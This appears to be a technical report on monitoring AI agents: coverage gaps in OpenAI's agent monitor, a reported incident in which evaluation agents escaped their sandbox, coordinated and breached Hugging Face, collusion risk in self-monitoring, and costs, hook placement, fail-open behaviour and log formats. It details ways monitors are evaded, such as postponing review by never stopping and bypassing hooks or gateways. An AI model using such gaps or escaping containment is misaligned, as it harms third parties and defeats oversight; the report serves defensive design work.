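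A low alert rate is reassuring only if the monitor misses little, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on real traffic. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported themselves, but people could spot those without it. It also scored perfectly in a test where agents tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI said the test was easier than real use in several ways.

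The monitor covered more than 99.9% of the traffic. The rest came mainly from bespoke or local set-ups, probably employees running agents through their own scripts or on their own machines. Reading the remaining traffic would cost almost nothing, but each of these set-ups would have to be connected to the monitor separately, and caching and cheaper models do not reduce that cost.

METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, later tested how complete the monitoring coverage was as of 21 July 2026. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring. Employees' programs can also reach the models through the Responses API. For models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, METR estimated that only 75% to 94% of the agent traffic through this API was eligible.

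The monitor could still miss eligible traffic. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, explains that the system did not review the moments when Codex summarised its earlier work. As a result, about 10% of the Codex traffic that it should have monitored between May and July may have gone unread. The monitor also started only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could postpone its review indefinitely by continuing to work. The program calling the model controlled two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI has since fixed most of the faults and was still working on one at the end of October. METR has not checked the fixes.

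### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 the danger came from a separate system that OpenAI used to evaluate models and did not monitor by default, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* (2026). OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tests that measures how well a model can find and use security flaws. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do.

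The agents found a flaw in an internal service for downloading software and reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, hoping to find material that would help them solve their tasks. About 1,200 agents were on their improvised message board, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and the next day connected it to the break-in.

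OpenAI had received earlier warnings, according to its technical report of August 2026. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert after agents scanned the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the service crashed on 4 July, another alert led responders to an administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline and fixed the known flaws. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents escaped again the next day. Detecting the activity sooner would not have helped much without a rule for when to stop a run.

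After the incident, OpenAI set a goal of "covering all workloads where the model is connected to tools", including training and evaluation. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If responders cannot confirm within 30 minutes that one of these severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it.

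### A model that watches its own kind

When OpenAI announced its coding monitor, critics asked why anyone should trust a model to report on itself, since if GPT-5.4 began to scheme, another copy might not report it. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the monitor agreed that collusion is a risk and that the company has to measure it. But he thought the strongest models currently make the best monitors, because the main problem so far is agents that are too eager to finish a task. A separate copy has no reason to hide an agent's misbehavior just because the agent wants to finish its coding task. He added that several monitors, including older models, read each run.

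Some experiments support using a strong model as the monitor. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes one in which agents pursued an extra task alongside their assigned one while another model monitored them. How often the monitor noticed the extra task depended on the relative strength of the two models. In OpenAI's tests, monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, partly because OpenAI had tuned the monitor's instructions for Sol.

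In the Hugging Face investigation, METR's investigators had too much material to read by hand and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They did not notice it lying in its analysis but were "not confident we would have detected it if it occurred", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* (2026), METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, calls the AI analysis "very credulous" because the agents' own reasoning often swayed it.

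A monitor from a different developer would make collusion less likely, though it might be just as easy to persuade. Adding one at the same price to read every finished transcript would raise the bank's bill from $3,000 to $6,000 a day. The bank could instead have the second model read only a sample, which would show how often the two models disagree but miss most of the individual disagreements.

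### What the alerts cost

At the 5.9% false positive rate assumed earlier, the bank spent more on reviewing alarms than on running the monitor. A more selective monitor makes review the smaller expense. At a 1% rate, the bank's 10,000 harmless runs a day produce 100 false alarms, which take about 17 hours to review at ten minutes each. At 0.1%, they produce ten, which one person can review in less than two hours.

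At the same $50 an hour, reviewing the 100 false alarms costs about $830 a day, compared with $3,000 for reading the transcripts. Review becomes the larger expense once the false positive rate exceeds 3.6%.

Reviewers may run out of attention before the bank runs out of money. If one dangerous run occurs each day and the monitor catches it, reviewers must find it among 101 alerts at the higher false-alarm rate, or among 11 at the lower. The bank can reduce false alarms by raising the monitor's threshold, but then the monitor misses more dangerous runs. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) compares monitoring agents to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and 71% report burnout. In its example of a bank's onboarding agent, the reviewer has to tell a defensible decision from a discriminatory one. A reviewer who knows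 banking well enough to do that probably earns more than $50 an hour.

Checking more often causes more false alarms. If a monitor checks each run 30 times and wrongly flags 0.1% of the checks, up to 3% of harmless runs will set off at least one alert. The bank would then have up to 300 false alarms a day instead of ten. The real figure would be lower because successive checks cover mostly the same text and tend to produce the same errors. Still, a monitor that works well when it checks once at the end of a run may raise far too many alerts when it checks after every step.

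False alarms also affect how fast people can respond. In October 2026, OpenAI let alerts wake its staff at night only if they came from the training of its most advanced models. Alerts from other traffic reached staff during working hours, and OpenAI had switched off paging for internal Codex traffic, according to Diario TI. An alert raised at night could therefore wait until morning, which limits the benefit of a monitor that finishes in minutes.

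### Reading everything, or only some of it

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring agents most heavily where the stakes are highest. An agent that summarises meeting notes needs less attention than one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. They argue that companies currently decide what to monitor based on engineering budgets instead of risk. They also want companies to be selective about what they log, because storing and processing every reasoning step and tool call becomes impractical.

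Suppose the bank runs ten agents as busy as the one that opens accounts, and only two of them can move money or open accounts. Reading every run of all ten would cost $30,000 a day. Reading every run of those two and a random 1% of the other agents' runs would cut that to $6,240.

Sampling works well for common faults. If a change to the agent's instructions makes it skip the sanctions check in 2% of runs, a 1% sample contains two such runs a day on average. The chance that two days' samples contain none is about 2%. The bank would find the fault for $30 a day, provided that the monitor detects skipped checks.

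Sampling works badly for rare events. Suppose five runs a year, out of 3.65 million, would do serious harm. A 1% sample has a 5% chance of including at least one of them, and a 5% sample has a 23% chance. When a single run can cause the loss the bank fears, the bank has to read every run, at least with the first stage of a cascade.

OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating, instead of sampling at random. A method like this finds more problems per dollar than random sampling if the classifiers target roughly the right problems. A random sample is still useful for finding problems the classifiers miss.

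The Hugging Face incident complicates the case against sampling. More than 50 agents found the message board within hours of its creation. If OpenAI had monitored a random 5% of the agents in its evaluations, it would have had a 92% chance of including at least one of those 50, so even light monitoring might have revealed the problem. But OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal coding and relied on the sandbox to contain the models under test. A company that uses risk to decide what to monitor can misjudge that risk, so reading a small share of the traffic it considers harmless is safer than reading none.

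### What OpenAI has built since

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI described a new system that combines these methods. Probes check most of the traffic first. Everything they flag, plus a random 5% of what they let through, goes to a model that reads the agent's recent work. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* (2026), internal Codex traffic and traffic from frontier reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) go straight to that model.

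If the model finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reads further back in the transcript and can run code to test the evidence. For sensitive work, another check compares the transcript with network logs, which can reveal actions the monitored agent did not mention. High-priority alerts typically reach a person within 15 minutes when paging is on.

For Codex and frontier training, OpenAI's monitor now reads at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work, which addresses the unread summaries that METR and Redwood found. OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes, so that an agent can't avoid review by never stopping. During training, the monitor runs alongside the agent, and training does not wait for it. OpenAI leaves the model's rewards unchanged when the monitor flags something, because a model that loses rewards for revealing its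 misconduct may learn to hide it.

OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from July through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is weak evidence of how the system would handle a new incident, because OpenAI ran the replay itself and already knew what had happened. A real escape in September is a better test. A model in training found a way to reach the internet, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later.

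OpenAI then paused its most advanced training for 11 days to strengthen its security, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026). For a large developer, such a pause may well cost more than the monitoring that led to it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that by 18 November the company had extended the monitoring to all internal deployments that use tools. The version for customers is more limited and covers tool use only by models above OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity risk. It monitors requests sent through the company's Responses API but not its Chat Completions API. It can pause a conversation and send an automatic alert to a business customer, but it does not routinely pass cases to OpenAI's reviewers. Even if the bank used one of the covered models, its own staff would have to deal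 with the alerts.

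## Where should a monitor attach so that it is written once and easily replaced?

OpenAI's monitor missed some custom setups because someone had to connect each one separately. Any deployer with many agents faces the same work, and the amount depends mainly on where the monitor attaches. It can attach to the model server, the software library behind the agent, event hooks in the agent program, a gateway that the agent's traffic crosses, or the operating system.

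A monitor's position also limits what it can catch. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can become an action, from an ordinary call to a tool on another server to a background process that keeps running after the agent has moved on, and works out which of them a check at each position would cover. A plain gateway is certain to cover one of the 15, and a check inside the agent program covers five. A check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, covers 13. Every program has to go through the kernel to open a file or a connection. The researchers compiled the list with help from two AI models and tested only four of the paths, so most of these figures come from reasoning about the designs.

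### Five places to attach

A monitor on the model server requires no work from the deployer, but a bank that rents a closed model depends on the developer to switch one on. The monitor processes every request and reply, but the agent's scripts run elsewhere, so it would detect a script that copied passport scans only if the agent's messages revealed the copying. It would also miss anything the bank sends to another developer's model.

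Many programmers build agents on a framework, such as OpenAI's Agents SDK, which is a software library that sends requests to the model, runs the tools and keeps track of the steps. A monitor attached to the framework receives the steps in order and knows which run they belong to, so it can check whether the sanctions search came before the account opened. Attaching one can be quick. LangChain's monitoring product connects to OpenAI's framework with a single call, according to the company's *Trace with OpenAI Agents SDK*. But frameworks change often, and according to *AgentSight*, monitoring code inside them needs constant updates and loses track of an agent as soon as it runs a shell command.

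Event hooks let the owner of a finished agent program add checks that run when particular events occur. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes 33 events that can trigger a hook. Before a tool call, Claude Code sends the hook a description of the call and waits for a response. A short script can recognise a command that would delete a whole folder and block it, and Claude Code then passes the reason to the model. The hook can also send the description to a web address or have a Claude model assess it, so a full monitor can be attached this way. Installing a hook takes one entry in a settings file, and administrators can impose hooks that users cannot switch off.

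Hooks have gaps that are easy to overlook. Until version 2.1.314, a Claude Code hook set to run on shell commands did not run when the agent started the same commands through a different tool. Claude Code's cloud sessions do not read the settings file on a user's own machine, so a hook installed only there does not run in them. And once a hook has allowed a script to start, it does not monitor what the script does.

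A gateway is a server that receives the agents' traffic and passes it on to tools or models. The bank's IT department can install one for all its agents, whatever framework they use, and point each agent to it by changing an address. The gateway can read the full text of each request, but agents can bypass it if they can reach tools or models another way. When Toyoda and colleagues tested a plain gateway, it recorded only the tool calls sent over HTTP, the web's protocol. They also tested a version that routed local tools through the gateway and blocked all other outgoing connections. By their analysis, this version checks three of the 15 paths and blocks a fourth. Gateways were still the largest group among the products they classified.

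AgentSight attaches to the operating system through eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel. It records which files the agent opens, which programs it starts and which connections it makes. It also reads the agent's exchange with the model by tapping the machine's encryption library, where the text is still readable. The agent needs no changes, and one installation can cover every agent on the machine. In a test with Claude Code, AgentSight slowed three programming tasks by 0.4% to 4.9%, although the researchers ran each task only three times. These figures probably leave out most of the work of the language model that interprets the records, because it runs in the background.

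Such recorders produce a lot of data with little meaning. In one staged attack, AgentSight captured 521 events and had to merge them into 37 before the language model reviewed them. Coverage can also fall well short of the 13 paths in practice. Toyoda and colleagues tried ActPlane, a tool that enforces rules in the kernel, on 15 test actions. It checked seven and missed eight, including all seven tool calls, because it had no hook in the right place. It also failed to load on two other versions of the Linux kernel.

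| Place | What the monitor can read | Who can install it | Work per deployment | Added delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model server | Requests, replies and internal values | Whoever runs the model | None for the deployer | Very little for a probe, seconds for a second model | What scripts do; other developers' models |
| Framework | Every step, in order | The deployer's programmers | None if on by default, otherwise one or more lines of code | Little, if it only records | Programs the agent starts; agents built on something else |
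| Event hooks | Each tool call before it runs | Users or administrators | One settings entry for each agent program | As long as the check takes | What a script does once it has started |
| Gateway | Full text of the traffic that crosses it | The IT department | One address, plus closing other routes | A network hop and the check | Local tools and direct connections |
| Operating system | Files, programs and connections | The machine's administrator | None after one installation per machine | 0.4% to 4.9% in one test | The purpose of an action; other machines |

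Adding a monitor at a second position does not always improve coverage. When Toyoda and colleagues combined a check in the agent program with a gateway, the pair covered all seven tool calls but missed the other eight test actions, including file writes and direct network connections. The check in the agent program covered just as much on its own. A recorder in the operating system complements that check better than a gateway does, because it can catch file writes and connections made without a tool call.

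This suggests that the bank should put a gateway in front of the account-opening tool, where a monitor can hold the application, and a recorder on the machine that runs the agent. The recorder could reveal the copied passport scans. The gateway handles requests one at a time, so each request needs a run identifier that lets the monitor find the earlier steps. The account system should also refuse any request that does not come through the gateway.

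### What comes switched on

A tool that comes switched on with the platform takes the deployer no work to install, while one that needs a code change has to be added D times, once for each deployment. The change may be a single line, but someone still has to test it, get it approved and release it. If that takes four hours per deployment, the firm with fifty small agents needs 200 hours.

According to OpenAI's *Tracing*, the company records a trace of every new agent session by default, including each step's inputs, outputs, duration and status. The traces go to OpenAI's servers. Grafana Labs' *Observing agentic AI workflows with Grafana Cloud* describes how to send them to another company's dashboard with "only a few lines of code".

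If a framework doesn't record its own activity by default, the next easiest option is automatic instrumentation, a package that makes it do so without programmers having to add a logging command at every step. Traceloop's *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation* needs one installation and one line of code. Traceloop released four versions of the package between 13 and 19 April 2026, so users may have to update it often.

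A default recorder can fail where a deployer most needs it. According to a copy of OpenAI's Agents SDK documentation, the company's tracing is unavailable to organisations that have arranged for it to keep none of their data. A bank that handles passport scans could well have such an arrangement and would then have to install its own recorder. In Databricks' *Tracing OpenAI Agents*, recording takes one line of code, but on the company's serverless machines, programmers have to switch it on explicitly for each library. A team that moves an agent there expecting recording to start automatically may collect nothing.

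Anyone who can change the settings of OpenAI's framework can turn off its tracing, for one run or for all runs. Hooks imposed by an administrator in Claude Code are harder to turn off. Default settings can also record too much. Traceloop's package saves prompts and replies unless the deployer turns this off, so applicants' personal details could end up in the bank's logs.

These defaults only produce records, and the bank would still pay $0.30 per run to have a model read them. Some platforms also build in checks. Microsoft Foundry, a cloud service for running agents, can apply them when an agent calls a tool and again when the tool responds, according to Toyoda and colleagues.

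### Hiding what is likely to change

A deployer should expect to replace its monitor at some point. Agent Security Index's *Agent audit & observability*, a directory updated in November 2026, lists 13 tools for recording and monitoring agents. Seven of them have been taken over by larger companies or are about to be, with six of those takeovers dating from 2026. One of the seven, Helicone, now gets only maintenance. The directory relies heavily on vendors' own claims and may earn money from featured listings, but neither is much reason to doubt its reports of takeovers.

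The standard advice on making parts easy to replace is more than fifty years old. In *On the Criteria to Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1971) compared two ways of dividing up a program that builds an alphabetical index. Programmers at the time usually made each processing step a module, so that one module read the lines, another rearranged the words and a third sorted the results. Every module depended on how the computer stored the lines, so changing the storage meant editing all of them.

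Parnas instead started with a list of decisions that were likely to change and gave each one its own module. Only one module contained the details of how the lines were stored. The others got words or characters from it through an interface, a fixed set of requests and answers, so they didn't have to change when the storage method did.

In the bank's case, the monitor, the model and the framework are likely to change. A minimal interface between them and the monitor needs only one function:

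check(trace) → score, reason, suggested action

The trace contains the steps so far and, if the monitor has to approve actions before the agent takes them, the proposed next action. The score is a number between 0 and 1. The reason is a sentence or two showing the reviewer which steps looked suspicious. The suggested action is to continue the run, hold it for a person, or stop it. The bank's own code makes the final decision, so the bank can change its policy without changing the monitor.

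Two monitors can follow this interface and still score the same runs differently. If one gives ordinary runs a score of about 0.1 and the other 0.4, a threshold chosen for the first will not work for the second. The bank can avoid this by defining the score as a rank, so that 0.99 means a run looks more suspicious than 99% of harmless runs. To convert a new monitor's scores to ranks, the bank has to run the monitor on a stored sample of ordinary applications.

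Suppose the bank has ten agents built on one framework, and each calls the monitor at three points: before it sends data outside the bank, before it does something that is hard to undo, and at the end of the run. Without an interface, code in 30 places has to read the framework's records, interpret the model's messages and build a request in the monitor's own format. With the interface, the ten agents share two adapters. The trace adapter turns the framework's records into a trace and calls the monitor at those three points, and the monitor adapter passes the trace to the monitor. Each agent connects to both adapters with one line of code at start-up.

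| What the bank replaces | Places to edit without the interface | Places to edit with it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor | 30 | 1: the monitor adapter |
| The model, if its message format changes | 30 | 1: the trace adapter |
| The framework | 30 | 11: the trace adapter and ten start-up lines |

The interface saves the least when the bank replaces the framework, because each agent has to connect to the new one. In every case, the bank still needs to test whether the monitor catches what it should. The interface also does little to make a probe reusable, because a probe works only with the model whose internal values it was trained on.

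Toyoda and colleagues built their test software this way. Agent programs, monitors and test tasks are all plug-ins, and a monitor that keeps its log in its own format comes with a small translator. This let them add a second gateway product alongside Microsoft's without changing the core software.

### What an interface costs

Designers who fix an interface too early leave out things that later monitors need. Anthropic's hooks could only run a shell command in October 2025, but a year later they could also call a web address, a tool, a model or a second agent. The bank's interface would become outdated in a similar way because it passes on only the steps of a run. A monitor that reads internal values or compares the transcript with network logs needs other data. Optional fields and a version number would leave some room for that data, and older monitors could ignore the new fields.

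An early choice of interface can limit what a monitor can do. OpenAI's interface for monitoring tools, for example, notifies a tool when a run or a step starts and ends, but doesn't let the tool return a verdict. The bank could use it to record its agent and raise an alarm, but would have to attach a monitor somewhere else to stop an account from opening.

Extra layers also add delay. Parnas warned that his design could run much more slowly than the usual one if every request between modules went through an elaborate procedure call. This delay matters less for monitors, because a translation takes milliseconds while running a second model takes seconds. But even short checks add up over a long run. Agent Security Index repeats the vendor Fiddler AI's claim that its checks take less than 80 milliseconds. At that speed, a check before each of the bank agent's 30 steps would make an applicant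 wait up to 2.4 seconds longer. Claude Code can filter out harmless calls so that they skip the check, but Anthropic calls the filter best-effort and recommends its permission system for strict rules.

Hooks are hard to move from one agent program to another. *GENESIS* (Aghayev, Elkael and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that write and test software for mobile networks. The agents' roles and procedures are written largely in plain text, which other programs can read with little adaptation. The paper calls hooks the least portable part, because each program offers different events and has its own rules for blocking an action. The system uses five of the 29 events that Claude Code offered at the time. A team that moved it to the OpenAI or LangGraph framework would have to find an equivalent for each of the five, which may not exist.

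A vendor can do this work once for all its customers. Agent Beacon, an open-source recorder in the directory, supports Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and more than 20 other agent programs, and converts their records to a common form. Its makers presumably have to keep up with changes in all of these programs. A deployer that uses only one or two agent programs may find it simpler to write its own hooks, as long as the hooks only call the shared interface.

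### When the monitor is down

Every monitor sometimes fails, for example by crashing, taking too long or returning an answer the agent program cannot read. The monitor fails open if the agent then carries on without a check, and fails closed if the agent has to stop.

Suppose the bank's monitor fails to respond 0.1% of the time and checks each run once, before the account opens. That affects ten runs a day. If the monitor fails open, the agent may open ten accounts without a check. If it fails closed, ten applicants wait for a clerk, who spends seven minutes on each, or a little over an hour in total. The bank already has clerks who phone applicants in doubtful cases, so failing closed costs it little.

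If applications stop whenever the monitor fails, checking every step interrupts many more of them. As with false alarms, 30 checks per run would raise the number of interrupted applications from ten a day to about 300 if the failures were independent. Real failures tend to cluster in outages, so the number would be lower on most days, but a one-hour outage would stop all of that hour's applications, about 400 on average.

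Failing open raises the risk of rare disasters mainly because monitor failures are not random. If they were, with five seriously harmful runs a year and a monitor that is down 0.1% of the time, a harmful run would coincide with a failure about once in 200 years. But an attacker may be able to overload the monitor, or an agent may produce a transcript too long for it to read. Someone may also have installed the monitor incorrectly, so that it never works. A monitor that fails open can stay broken like this for months, while one that fails closed exposes the mistake within minutes because nobody can open an account.

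Claude Code's hooks fail open on most events. If someone mistypes the path to the script that checks a command, the hook never runs. Claude Code shows an error, but the call goes ahead if the ordinary permission rules allow it. A script that exits with code 1, the usual signal for failure, doesn't block anything either, because Claude Code treats only code 2 as a refusal. Since version 2.1.295, the "onFailure" setting can make command and web hooks fail closed.

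The default response to a failed monitor also varies within Anthropic's own products. On Windows computers without Git Bash, some failed hooks block the tool call even though the same settings would let it through on a Mac. In Anthropic's library for building agents, a check that times out also blocks the call. A company that copies its monitor from one environment to another therefore has to test what happens when the monitor fails.

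Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, argue for failing closed. In their design, a separate layer checks each action before it has any effect outside the agent, and refuses it unless the rules clearly allow it. They don't report how often this would stop legitimate work. OpenAI, by contrast, asks tools that use its tracing interface to handle errors without disrupting the agent. That makes sense for a tool that only records, since a full disk should not stop the bank from serving customers, but it would be the wrong rule for the check before an account opens.

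The bank can choose whether each action fails open or closed when the monitor is down. Opening an account or sending data outside the bank should fail closed, while looking up an address can fail open. The bank can keep the traces of actions that went ahead unchecked and run the monitor on them once it is working again. This comes too late to prevent harm, but it limits how long a problem stays hidden.

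A monitor can also be running but not working, in which case neither rule takes effect. Toyoda and colleagues check for this before each test by sending an action that the monitor has to refuse. They begin the test only after the monitor has refused it and the refusal has appeared in the log. The bank could do the same with an invented applicant whose name is on a dummy sanctions list. Running this check every ten minutes, at about 60,000 tokens each time, would add 144 readings a day and cost about $43 a day.

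## What does a shared log format save, and what does it leave out?

The bank's trace adapter translates the records of one framework for one monitor. Other firms need the same kind of translation for other frameworks and tools. Without a common format, each pair of framework and tool needs its own adapter, so eight agent frameworks and five monitoring tools need 8 × 5 = 40 adapters. With a common format, each framework needs one adapter to write records in that format and each tool needs one to read them, for a total of 8 + 5 = 13.

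If an adapter takes 40 hours to write and test, the common format saves 1,080 hours. It also reduces upkeep, because when a framework changes its records, someone has to repair one adapter instead of five. Adding a ninth framework also takes one new adapter instead of five. But a change to the format itself can break all 13 adapters, so the format has to stay fairly stable.

With a shared format, a deployer with one framework and one tool would need two adapters instead of one. It would still benefit, because other people have usually written both adapters already and because it can later switch tools without changing its agents. Each framework still requires work, which OpenTelemetry (2026) describes as finding places in the framework where a recorder can attach, mapping the framework's operations to the common names, testing the result and repairing it whenever the framework changes.

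### How OpenTelemetry describes a run

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that many companies already use to monitor ordinary software. It provides libraries that record what a program does, a protocol for sending the records, and the Collector, a program that receives, processes and forwards them. Its "semantic conventions" are agreed names for the fields in these records, so that every tool uses the same name for, say, the number of tokens in a model's input.

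The conventions for generative AI use three main kinds of span. An `invoke_agent` span covers the agent's whole run, a `chat` span covers one call to the model, and an `execute_tool` span covers one call to a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires an agent span to name the operation and the model's provider. The span should also give the agent's name, the agent's version and the conversation's identifier if these are available. Other fields record the model, the number of tokens read and written, and the reason the model stopped.

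Each span also carries identifiers for its trace, itself and its parent, which is the span it belongs under. A recorder normally sends a span when its step ends, so the agent span often arrives last. The monitoring tool groups spans by trace identifier and uses the parent identifiers to place each span under its parent.

This works across several programs only if each one passes the trace identifier to the next. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system in which five agents record their calls with OpenTelemetry but each writes its own log. Anyone following a request from one agent to another has to join the logs. If the agents passed the trace identifier along with the request, their records would be linked directly.

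Here is a trace of the bank's agent, with invented figures and only four calls to the model instead of thirty:

| Span | Name | Parent | Start | Duration | Main attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `invoke_agent` account-opening | none | 0.0 s | 14.2 s | Agent version 3.2 |
| 2 | `chat` | 1 | 0.0 s | 3.1 s | 2,000 tokens read; stopped to call a tool |
| 3 | `execute_tool` read_passport | 1 | 3.1 s | 0.8 s | No error |
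| 4 | `chat` | 1 | 3.9 s | 2.9 s | 4,000 tokens read; stopped to call a tool |
| 5 | `execute_tool` search_sanctions | 1 | 6.8 s | 0.6 s | No error |
| 6 | `chat` | 1 | 7.4 s | 3.3 s | 6,000 tokens read; stopped to call a tool |
| 7 | `execute_tool` open_account | 1 | 10.7 s | 1.1 s | No error |
| 8 | `chat` | 1 | 11.8 s | 2.4 s | 8,000 tokens read; finished |

This trace shows a monitor that the agent searched the sanctions list before it opened the account, but not whether it searched for the right person. Suppose the applicant typed "Kate Moran" on the website but her passport says "Ekaterina Moranova". If the agent searched for "Kate Moran" and found no match, the trace would look the same.

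The name the agent searched for is in the tool's arguments, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default because they can contain sensitive data. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that the log contains only metadata by default, such as model names, token counts and durations. To record prompts, replies, tool arguments and results, the deployer has to turn that setting on. Traceloop's package records this content by default, so a deployer needs to check its own logs to see what they contain.

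### How far the conventions have settled

OpenTelemetry had not declared the conventions stable by August 2026, when their status was still "Development", according to Wang (of the software company TrueFoundry) in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). It had moved them to a separate repository in June so that they could change at their own pace, and that repository had no official release by 21 August. Before the move, the stable fields on the agent span were the error type and the server's address and port, which OpenTelemetry also uses for ordinary software. The fields specific to AI, whose names begin with `gen_ai`, were all in development.

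The field names have already changed in ways that break tools. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` and reorganised how logs store chat history, according to Greptime (2026), a database vendor. Additions in the next four versions included fields for tool definitions, cached tokens and reasoning tokens. To protect existing users, OpenTelemetry told developers whose packages wrote the older names to keep using them unless the user asks for the new ones. Two packages can therefore follow the project's instructions and still record the same fact under different names.

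Vendors have adopted the standard faster than it has developed. VS Code Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, exports traces, metrics and events through OpenTelemetry. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both export log events and metrics, and Claude Code also has traces in beta. Frameworks such as Pydantic AI, Microsoft Agent Framework and AWS Strands write the newer names without an add-on. Honeycomb's *Instrumenting AI Agents*, a monitoring vendor's manual, also tells customers to use the conventions.

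### When everyone adds their own fields

A program can send its records through OpenTelemetry's protocol and still use its own field names. If each of the eight frameworks used a different name for the field that holds tool arguments, each of the five tools would have to handle all eight names. The 40 translations would again be needed, in addition to the 13 adapters.

In *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Groves (2026) ranks packages by how well they follow the conventions. Groves is an engineer at Datadog, which sells monitoring tools, and he calls the ranking personal, but the faults he lists are specific. Vercel's AI SDK mainly uses its own names and only partly covers the common ones. Spring AI uses the common names but sends numbers as text, so a tool has to convert them before it can add up tokens. Langfuse and OpenInference had adapters that replaced the common names with their own.

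Such mismatches often cause no error message. A dashboard that looks for token counts under the wrong name shows zero. Groves also found that OpenLIT, a recording package, stored tool calls as fields of the parent span instead of as separate spans. If the bank's monitor looked for `execute_tool` spans that send data outside the bank, it would find none in such a log, and the bank might wrongly conclude that no data had been sent out. A rule that flags runs without a sanctions search would fail more visibly, because it would flag all 10,000 runs a day.

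Many companies write their own recording code, and this code varies the most in quality. Groves warns that a language model asked to write it tends to copy field names from before version 1.37, because most existing code uses them. He recommends inspecting the raw spans and checking them with Weaver, an OpenTelemetry program that can compare field names with the official list. For the bank, the cheapest check is probably to send the invented applicant from its monitor test through the agent and confirm that each expected field arrives with the right kind of value.

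### OpenInference and formal standards

OpenInference, the main alternative vocabulary, comes from the monitoring company Arize. It is built on OpenTelemetry, so its spans use the same protocol and structure. It covers model calls, retrieved documents and tool calls, but many of its field names begin with `llm` instead of `gen_ai`. Companies like Arize started their own vocabularies in 2023 and early 2024, before OpenTelemetry offered much for AI.

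The two are now merging. AdrianaVillela, writing on the forum of the monitoring vendor Dynatrace, reports that Arize donated OpenInference to OpenTelemetry in June 2026. It is to become the foundation of OpenTelemetry's own recording packages for AI, which so far support only Python. The Collector has a component with ready-made translations from the names used by OpenInference and one other vocabulary, OpenLLMetry, into the common ones. Users have to write any other translations themselves. A company that runs its traces through the component can keep its old recorders and make the change in one place. The component cannot restore information that the recorders never saved.

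Formal standards for AI logging mainly specify which events to record, so a company still needs something like OpenTelemetry to give those events names that a monitoring tool can read. One such standard, ISO/IEC 24970, "AI system logging", was still a draft in 2025. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC took up the same project as part of their work on standards for the EU's AI Act. Two related standards don't provide a log format, because ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation should manage its AI systems and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on risk.

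### How much there is to store

Text takes about four bytes per token. If the log records each new step once, the bank agent's 60,000 tokens take up 240 KB per run, or 2.4 GB a day. If it records the full prompt at every call, it stores all 930,000 tokens the agent reads, including repeats, or about 3.7 MB per run and 37 GB a day.

A bank that switches on full recording may get the larger figure without choosing it. OpenTelemetry's field for input messages holds the chat history sent to the model, and each call sends the history so far, so the log records earlier messages again with every call. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes the same pattern in LangGraph, an agent framework that saves a cumulative snapshot at each step.

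The gap widens as runs get longer. Recording full prompts takes about 15 times as much space for a 30-step run and about 150 times as much for a 300-step run with steps of the same size, or 361 MB per run instead of 2.4 MB. Compression removes much of the repetition if the storage system compresses a run's prompts together.

The bank can afford even 37 GB a day. At a hypothetical $1 per gigabyte to receive and store the logs, it would pay $37 a day for full prompts or $2.40 for recording each step once, compared with $3,000 for having a model read the transcripts. Leaving out the text altogether would not save much either. A run has about 60 spans, so at 1 KB of metadata each, the bank would still store 0.6 GB a day. Images can matter more, since one 1 MB passport scan per applicant adds 10 GB a day.

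The main reason to keep less is privacy. A full log duplicates the bank's most sensitive customer data, so anyone who can read it to fix a bug can also read customers' passports.

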